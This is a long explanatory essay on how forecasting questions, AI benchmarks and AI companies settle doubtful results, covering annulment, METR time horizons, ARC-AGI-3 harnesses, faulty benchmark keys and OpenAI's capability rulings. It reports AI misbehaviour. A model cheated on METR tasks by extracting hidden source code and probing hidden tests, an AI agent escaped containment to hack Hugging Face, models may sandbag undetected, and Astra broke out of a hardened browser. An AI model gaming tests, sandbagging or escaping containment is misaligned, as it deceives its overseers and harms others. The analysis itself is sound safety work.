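In this example, annulment lowers the forecast almost as much as a default "no" does, even though nobody wins or loses, because 150 of the 185 questions that the platform cancels were about events that really happened. Kalshi's use of the last traded price has the same effect on a forecast, since paying someone the price she has just paid is the same as giving her a refund. If the price is p, a trader expects a share to pay 0.15 + 0.185p. The price is fair when this equals p, which again gives 18.4%.

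A different split would give the right answer: if the judge resolved every contested case as 81% "yes", the share that were real, the best forecast would be (150 + 0.81 × 185)/1,000 = 30%. Manifold lets creators resolve a market to a percentage, and *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay by a Manifold user called dreev, recommends this for ambiguous outcomes. However, the forecast equals the chance of the event only if the percentage is the judge's probability that the event happened. In dreev's version, 75% can also mean that something partly happened.

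### What the default hides about AI agents

In the invented question, the answer defaults to "no" when people dispute the wording, but also when the victim never notices the harm, when nobody can show that an AI agent caused it, or when the companies involved don't disclose it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the true chance of serious harm from AI agents before 2028 is 10%. Someone notices 70% of such harms, investigators trace 60% of those to an AI agent, and someone publishes enough evidence in 80% of the traced cases. Only about 34% of harms (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) can then lead to a "yes", so the best forecast is about 3.4%. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated, because about 3.4% of questions like this would resolve "yes", but a safety official who read it as the danger from AI agents would underestimate that danger by a factor of about three.

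Evidence can emerge slowly, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI failed to notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it was clear that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model was behind it. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI: AI escapes test environment and hacks Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. A question about OpenAI's models that accepted evidence only until 20 July would have resolved "no".

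Changes in the forecast can mislead readers too. Suppose that a year later the true chance of harm has doubled to 20%, but agents have become better at hiding evidence, so that only 15% of harms can lead to a "yes". The best forecast falls from 3.4% to 3%. A law that forced companies to report incidents could double the forecast without any change in the danger. Readers could correct for this by dividing the forecast by the share of harms that would be discovered, but nobody knows that share. Reviews of old records, such as Anthropic's, are probably the best way to estimate it, since they turn up unreported cases.

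Sandbagging is an extreme case, because a model that sandbags successfully leaves the question at "no". By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests without finding any unprompted sandbagging. But it had found that monitoring only what a model writes was largely ineffective at detecting it. If the question resolves "no" at the end of 2027, models may not have sandbagged, or they may have done so without being detected.

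### Why "no" is still the usual choice

Still, "no" is a sensible default for many questions. Nobody has to investigate every rumour, and forecasters can predict how doubtful cases will be settled without studying a judge's temperament. The default also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that something has changed, which matters most when the event is rare.

A default "no" often distorts a forecast less than the example with a 30% event suggests. If the event has only a 1% chance and the rates of contested cases stay the same, the best forecast is 0.5% under a default "no" and 6% under a default "yes". Even with a judge who is right 80% of the time, the best forecast is 1.9%, nearly double the true figure, because in most contested cases the event didn't happen. With these rates, a default "no" is more accurate than a default "yes" whenever the event's chance is below about 9%. Many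 of the catastrophes that people in AI safety worry about are less likely than that, at least in any single year.

A default "no" is also hard for most traders to exploit. Someone who wants a false "yes" has to produce convincing evidence, whereas under a 50–50 rule she could profit just by making a clear "no" look doubtful. The exception is a company that holds the evidence of its own model's misbehaviour, because it can get a "no" by staying silent. This makes the rule weakest in the cases most important to AI safety.

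UMA's token-holders have another reason to doubt late claims. After the deadline of a market on whether Tesla would launch a driverless taxi service before July, someone proposed "yes" based on an event from weeks earlier. "Yes" shares were trading at around 10 cents at the time of that event. Polymarket Guide argues that if the event had clearly qualified, somebody would have proposed "yes" soon afterwards and the price would have risen. That argument is reasonable for taxis on public streets, which thousands of people can see, but weak for a break-in that the victim hasn't discovered.

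Weak evidence is still weak when nothing better is coming, but traders sometimes argue that a doubtful event has to count because nothing clearer is likely to happen before the deadline. Polymarket Guide calls this argument "resolution by necessity". One of its examples is a market on whether Joe Biden would fall asleep during a debate, where a video of him nodding with his eyes closed might be the best evidence anyone would get. If clear evidence can't realistically be expected, the question's author should set a lower standard of proof before forecasting opens.

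### What annulment removes from the record

Annulling a question is fairest when the doubt comes from its wording. Suppose one forecaster takes "without authorisation" to mean that an agent went beyond its operator's instructions, and reports 5%. Another takes it to mean that the victim gave no permission, and reports 60%. If the question defaults to "no", the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and the second gets 0.36.

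Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and contract law has a similar remedy. In an 1864 English case, a buyer and a seller had agreed on the sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name and each side meant a different one, so the court refused to hold the buyer to the deal.

However, annulment can be unfair in less obvious ways. dreev points out that it wastes the work of everyone who forecast the question, and that on Manifold it also takes back the profits of traders who had already sold their shares. If traders expect a market to be annulled, they have less reason to research it. A dishonest creator could bet heavily that aliens will arrive by Christmas and collect if they do. If they don't, he could start an argument about what "aliens" means and suggest that refunding everyone would be fairest.

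dreev's rule of thumb is that annulment may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one outcome than under another. The mathematics supports this. Let e be the chance of the event, a the share of questions that the platform annuls when the event happens, and b the share it annuls when it doesn't. A forecaster who reports p expects a penalty of

e(1 − a)(1 − p)² + (1 − e)(1 − b)p².

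Annulment therefore gives the two outcomes different weights unless a and b are equal. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that weighting a proper scoring rule by outcome in this way makes it improper. Here the forecaster's best report has odds of

e/(1 − e) × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

If a equals b, these are the true odds, and annulment does not distort the forecast. In the example with a 30% event, a is 50% and b is 5%, so the odds are 3/7 × 0.5/0.95 = 0.226, which gives the 18.4% in the table. In the market on aliens, if the true chance is 1% and the creator gets nine out of ten "no" outcomes annulled, the best forecast rises to about 9%.

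Markets meant to guide a decision have a related problem. In dreev's example, someone sets up a market on whether he would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and the market is cancelled if he doesn't buy it. A trader who thinks he would regret the purchase gains nothing by talking him out of it, because her bet would be cancelled. An AI company would give traders the same weak incentive to warn it if it ran a market on whether releasing a model would lead to a serious incident, and cancelled the market if it held the model back.

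How much this matters depends on how often platforms cancel questions. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) covers 802,863 Polymarket markets from January 2023 to May 2026. Only 3,491 of them, or 0.4%, ended in a 50–50 split, a cancellation or some other result that wasn't a plain "yes" or "no". FutureSearch put the annulment rate on Metaculus at roughly 8%, almost 20 times as high. These rates are a poor measure of how clear each platform's questions are, because many Polymarket markets are about things that are easy to check, such as prices and sports results, and because Polymarket's leaning towards "no" turns doubtful cases into ordinary resolutions.

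Nobody seems to have measured how much annulment distorts forecasters' track records, but a related result suggests that even a few missing questions can matter. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examines a sample of Metaculus questions, 35 of which (1.7%) were included only because they had resolved ahead of schedule. It finds that, for the same forecasts, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often when these questions were included. Annulled questions aren't a random sample either, since they tend to be the ones whose wording or evidence caused trouble.

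A platform could at least show how much the annulled questions might matter. Suppose forecasters gave 100 events a 20% chance, the platform annulled eight of the questions, and 18 of the other 92 resolved "yes". The published frequency would be 19.6%, which looks almost perfect, but the true frequency could be anywhere from 18% to 26%, depending on the eight annulled cases. The platform could print that range next to its calibration figures and list the annulled questions by subject, so that readers could see whether questions about AI were annulled more often than others.

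## How do AI benchmarks settle doubtful results?

Question writers often try to do without a judge by tying a forecast to a published benchmark score, as in "Will any model score at least 50% on this test by December?" But whoever runs the test has already decided which answers count as correct, which tasks are too faulty to use and how much help a model may have. Those decisions also settle the doubtful cases for every forecast that depends on the score.

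Even grading mathematics takes judgment. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a meeting at Harvard where mathematicians graded proofs written by AI systems. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, a standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

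Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark marks only the final answer, giving one point if it is correct and none otherwise. The drawback is that a model can get full marks using a method nobody intended. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, using numerical shortcuts he hadn't meant to allow, and that the solutions counted because they were valid.

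### What if the model cheats?

A shortcut is harder to accept when the model breaks the test's rules to find it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

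To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The curve has roughly the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the length of the task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. For a strong model, the few longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses that point. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

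GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

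METR published three estimates, which correspond to three ways of resolving a contested forecasting question:

| How cheating counts | Equivalent for a forecasting question | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | "No" | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, because METR discards the attempt | Annulment | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
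| As success | "Yes" | More than 270 hours | None published |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Discarding the doubtful attempts also affects the measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a 30-hour task ten times, with one honest success, three honest failures and six attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if the six attempts are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. If it had cheated all ten times, discarding those attempts would remove the task from the results. METR lost several of its most informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

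Discarding attempts, like annulling questions, is fair only if the discarded ones would have turned out like the rest. If a model cheats because it can't do the task, METR's standard rule is right to count the attempt as a failure. But if it cheats because cheating is quicker, it might have succeeded honestly, in which case the rule underestimates it. The attempt often doesn't show which is true. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewriting a prompt could change the score.

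METR based its conclusions on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, rather than on its own number. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the published report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) A forecasting question that resolves on METR's number would still have to be settled by that number.

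### A market that depends on METR's rule

The Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* resolves to the longest 50% time horizon of any model released by 31 August 2026. It stays open until 31 October to give METR time to publish. In February 2026, traders gave a 32% chance to a result between 8 and 12 hours, 36% to one between 12 and 16 hours, and 5% to 24 hours or more.

If the result depended only on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's standard rule would put it between 8 and 12 hours, and either of the other treatments would put it at 24 hours or more. A forecaster who had given a 5% chance to 24 hours or more would score very well on that range under the standard rule and very badly under either of the others.

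According to The Decoder, METR had already put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is too low to affect the market, and somebody has to decide whether "at least 16 hours" belongs in the range from 16 to 24 hours or the one above it. If METR had discarded the cheating or counted it as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would have put the market in the top range, and Mythos Preview's result wouldn't matter.

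The market's criteria call for METR's "headline" result. This favours the estimate that follows METR's standard rule, but a trader could reply that METR has no headline result for a model if it disowns all three of its numbers. The criteria allow the market to be cancelled if METR stops publishing a headline figure and moves to tests that are hard to compare with the old ones, but the market's author apparently didn't consider a model that cheats.

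In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders bet on 18 thresholds from 6 to 50 hours, and the market again has no rule on cheating. A horizon of 11.3 hours passes three of the thresholds, and one of 71 hours passes them all. One commenter had informally polled about a dozen METR staff on a similar question, and on average they gave it only about a 60% chance of avoiding an ambiguous resolution.

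Other forecasting questions include rules for doubtful scores. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* excludes anything that AI experts would consider "cheating" and requires a "rough consensus" of experts to accept the score, without naming the experts or saying how many must agree. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* accepts a new set of METR tasks if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, but someone would have to judge whether it is. A simpler rule would be, "If METR publishes several figures, use the one that counts cheating as failure." The question would then have a definite answer, although that answer would still depend on METR's decisions about which attempts were cheating.

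### How much help may a model have?

Everyone agrees that a model shouldn't steal the answers, but people disagree more about whether it may use its own memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

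With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can take notes and choose which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also lets it use features built by its own developer. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so it can keep using earlier work. Switching to this harness improves the score more than increasing the model's reasoning effort does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

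ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had made the case for its own features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled it because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its conversations raised its scores.

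OpenAI's argument is reasonable, because a person playing one of these games remembers her earlier thoughts without deciding what to write down, and customers can use the features too. But ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning, and comparisons between companies are hard to interpret when each uses its own setup. The two scores measure different things, and ARC Prize has sensibly decided to publish both from now on, along with the conditions for each.

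Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. The Next Web reports that many outlets, itself included, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score.

A question such as "Will a model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027?" would therefore have resolved "yes" in September 2026 on one harness and remained open on the other. Adding "according to the official leaderboard" would not settle it, because the leaderboard will list both results. The question's writer has to name the harness, and should preferably say whether other aids are allowed. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that let it write and run its own code. It treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who tested the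 games had no such tools.

Letting models search the web would ruin a test whose answers are online, but Epoch AI allows it during FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the problems are not public and that looking up mathematics papers is fair.

### When the test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. In each, a model has to fix a bug without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

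By early 2026, scores were rising more slowly than before, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. If one of them flagged a fault, another team checked it. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, of two main kinds:

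- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected many correct solutions. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests came from a fix for three.

The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could legitimately solve any of those, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A forecaster who thought a score of 90% by the end of the year was unlikely could have been right for reasons unrelated to programming ability.

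Models can also pass a faulty test by recalling the answer from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some original problems or solutions. A rising score could therefore reflect better recall of the benchmark, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

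The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, where overly strict tests are likely to turn up. It would have missed most tests that accept bad solutions, because those would mostly be among the problems the model passed. Such an audit will nearly always conclude that models are better than their scores, a conclusion that a company selling models may welcome. In this case the faults look genuine, and OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check.

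OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

Epoch AI went further and corrected its FrontierMath benchmark. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now check them. It published the result on 12 June, as reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4, the hardest. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

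Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models now scored higher "across the board", but their ranking stayed much the same. One would expect this after a faulty answer key is corrected, because a wrong key marks correct answers as mistakes and a model is unlikely to make exactly the same error. The change in the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro shows how large the effect can be. Its original scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the later ones from a newsletter in which Mikhail Doroshenko tracks benchmark results.

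| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original set | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 50% of 290 private problems | 82.5% of 285 |
| Tier 4 | 38% of 48 private problems | 58.5% of 41 |

Removing bad problems can't explain most of the rise. On Tier 4, the model went from 18 correct answers to 24. Even if it had failed all seven problems Epoch removed, their removal alone would have raised its score only to 18 out of 41, or 44%. The six additional correct answers must have come from corrected problems or from a new attempt that went better.

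Going by the benchmark owner's published scores, a question about whether GPT-5.4 Pro could pass 50% on Tier 4 would have resolved "no" on the original set and "yes" on the corrected one. In most disputes about wording, a judge can go back to the text that forecasters saw when they made their predictions, but here the benchmark itself changed.

Epoch also has a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of its problems. One check is to compare how OpenAI's models do on problems the company has seen and on those it hasn't. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those Epoch held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. With so few problems, neither gap is good evidence of whether OpenAI's access helped its model.

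### Was the answer harmful?

Many safety benchmarks test whether a model will help with something dangerous. Unlike mathematics problems, these tests don't have clear correct answers, so a grader has to decide whether each reply is harmful. This can be hard to judge, for example when a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock but recommends a book on the subject, or gives faulty instructions for making a poison.

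Benchmarks usually settle doubtful results with a small panel. For JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark of attempts to get models to ignore their safety training, Patrick Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 replies. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. Each decision was yes or no, so the three always produced a majority, and its view became the correct label. People can't label every reply from every new model, so the benchmark uses an AI model as its regular grader. Chao and colleagues chose one that matched the human majority about 91% of the time.

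Figures like these are less reassuring than they sound, because graders agree easily when harmful replies are rare. Two graders who each call 5% of replies harmful at random will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two graders who each flag 5% of replies agree on 95% of them, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47, which is mediocre.

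Grading errors can also hide differences between models. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses several AI models together as its grader and compares each chatbot with a reference system. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable replies as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a grader catches 90% of unacceptable replies but also wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. The reference system really gives unacceptable replies 1% of the time, and a new chatbot does so 4% of the time. The grader would flag

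- 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85% of the reference system's replies;
- 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4% of the chatbot's.

The chatbot appears to be only 1.44 times as bad as the reference, so it gets "Good". Its true rate is four times the reference's, and it should get "Poor". This grader is correct on about 95% of replies.

The benchmark's owner can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates. If m is the share of replies flagged, a the share of bad replies that the grader catches and b the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the true rate of bad replies is (m − b)/(a − b), which gives (8.4 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 4%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in b. If the owner thought b was 4% when it was really 5%, it would estimate a rate of 5.1% instead of 4%. Measuring b that precisely would require people to check thousands of harmless replies, which is dull and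 expensive.

A benchmark with an even number of graders needs a rule for ties. Suppose two people label 1,000 replies. They agree that 20 are harmful and 950 are harmless, and they disagree on the other 30. The rate of harmful replies is 2% if ties count as harmless, 5% if they count as harmful and about 2.1% if the benchmark drops them. Dropping them gives almost the same result as counting them as harmless, whereas dropping METR's doubtful attempts multiplied the estimate by six. Nobody can tell which way a neutral-looking rule will push a score without checking where the doubtful cases fall. A third person could break the ties, but that person's view of what counts as harmful would then determine up to three percentage points of the result.

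Deception is harder to grade than harm because it depends on what the model believes. MASK, a 2025 benchmark from the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, asks a model about a fact in neutral conditions and again when it has a reason to lie. If the two answers conflict, the benchmark counts the second as a lie. This helps separate dishonesty from ignorance, but some models give different answers to neutral questions from one day to the next, so a grader has to decide whether the model had any belief to lie about.

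### Objection periods for benchmarks

A benchmark's owner could catch some of these problems by inviting objections before anyone relies on the scores. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI did this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions released in early 2025. They offered rewards to people who reported faulty questions, removed some, and then finalized the set at 2,500 questions.

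This caught some errors, but FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, reported that July that published evidence contradicted the answers to nearly 30% of the chemistry and biology questions it had examined. A later review by the exam's organisers, covering similar subjects, found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Both figures depend on who did the checking, but they suggest that a few months is too short for objections when only a handful of people in the world can tell whether an answer is right and those people are busy.

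People can object only to problems they can see, but models can train on a public test, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Epoch keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private, which makes it much harder to memorise but gave outsiders little chance of finding the errors. One compromise is to show each private problem to a few specialists under a confidentiality agreement and pay them for every mistake they find, including mistakes in problems that models appear to solve.

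Forecasters need to know how a late correction to a benchmark will affect their scores. A question could use the version of the benchmark that was current when the question opened, which protects people who studied that version but may reward them for predicting errors in its answer key. Or it could follow the owner's corrections up to a fixed date, which is closer to what most people want to know about AI. With FrontierMath, forecasters in early 2026 would have had to predict the results of Epoch's audit as well as the models' performance under the second rule, so a question writer who chooses that rule should tell forecasters if an audit is under way. The benchmark's owner could help by running leading models on both versions after a correction, so that questions tied to the old version can still be resolved.

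## When is "yes" the cautious default?

AI companies also have to act on doubtful test results when they decide how closely to guard a new model. OpenAI has several times treated a model as dangerous without definitive evidence that it was, and called this a precaution. A forecasting platform that counts doubtful cases as "no" would probably call itself cautious too.

"Conservative" has the same two meanings as "cautious". A conservative judge of forecasts doesn't credit an event until somebody proves it, while a conservative safety engineer assumes a danger is present until somebody rules it out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses the word in the engineer's sense. If a model may be sandbagging on safety tests, the company can assume "a conservative upper bound" on its ability. The forecasting question about sandbagging defaults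 to "no" unless a company or auditor confirms a case, so the same suspicion wouldn't change the answer.

A person can be cautious in both ways at once. Shooting instructors teach pupils to treat every gun as loaded, but a pupil who follows that rule can still bet that a particular gun is empty.

### OpenAI's precautionary rulings

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

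In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gave mixed evidence on whether the agent could do this. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while an earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. But it did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions, and other experts found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

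OpenAI treated the launch as High anyway. It explained that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several minor improvements could together take a model across it. This is a good argument, because a company that asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last could answer "no" every time and still end up far past the threshold. In a post on X that Fortune (2025) quoted, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, held up the decision as an example for other developers.

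In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar ruling about hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule that out. This precaution isn't automatic, since OpenAI had judged the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be very capable in cybersecurity but not High.

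On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not classified the model as Critical. In February, however, the same wording, "cannot rule out", had been enough for OpenAI to treat a model as High.

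The ruling came on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. To be Critical in cybersecurity, a model must do at least one of two things without a person guiding it:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems";
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

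Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of them in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

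This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier rulings, but applying the definition still takes judgment. A sceptic could ask whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, or whether the trials covered "all severity levels". OpenAI says it considers all the available evidence together, which is sensible for a safety decision but leaves a forecasting question open to dispute.

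Anthropic has ruled the other way, finding in its system cards for Mythos 5, in June 2026, and Opus 5.5, in September, that the models had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These rulings don't make Anthropic the less cautious company in general, since in May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. A finding of "not crossed" can mean either that tests ruled out a capability or that they failed to show it, and a forecaster needs to know which.

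### Can anyone overturn a ruling?

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can reject the group's advice or decide without consulting it.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Foundation is the non-profit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee can "supposedly" halt a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's rulings "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

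Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results. Outside experts can contribute if OpenAI invites them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, takes a similar approach to outside experts. Neither document gives outsiders the power to overturn a ruling or a fixed period in which to object. Astra had been released by 3 September, two days after OpenAI announced that it was Critical. A regulator might still step in under its own powers.

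Outsiders would struggle to object in any case, because the company holds most of the evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the week after that model's launch, makes the related complaint that nobody outside OpenAI could disprove a claim to have met its security standard for High models. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisory group and to let outsiders enforce its thresholds.

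### How likely must the danger be?

OpenAI explains in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. Taken literally, this would apply to every model, since no test reduces a probability to zero. Somebody has to decide how small a probability the company can ignore, and neither framework gives a figure.

The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. If the company assumes that the capability is absent, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of P × (cost of a miss). If it assumes that the capability is present, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm). It should therefore assume that the capability is present when

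P × (cost of a miss) > (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, this is the same as P > 1/(k + 1).

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Assume the capability is present if P is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

The weight given to a miss should include only the harm that safeguards would have prevented. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm but safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, k falls to 10 and the cutoff rises to 9.1%.

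The rule explains how a company can reasonably act without definitive evidence. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help to rule a capability out but can't prove that a model has it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is High. It runs a test that 99% of High models would pass, along with 30% of other models. If the model fails, the probability drops to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.63), or about 0.2%, which is low enough to rule High out. If it passes, the probability rises to 0.099/(0.099 + 0.27), or about 27%. A company whose cutoff is lower than that should apply the safeguards, even though the model probably isn't High. A forecaster with the same information should also put the chance that the model is High at 27%, but she doesn't need a cutoff, because a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the probability.

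Sandbagging could make a failed test much less reassuring. If 40% of High models would fail, on purpose or otherwise, the probability that a model is High after it fails is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.63), or 6%. That is above the 4.8% cutoff, so the company should keep the safeguards on.

### Objections to assuming the worst

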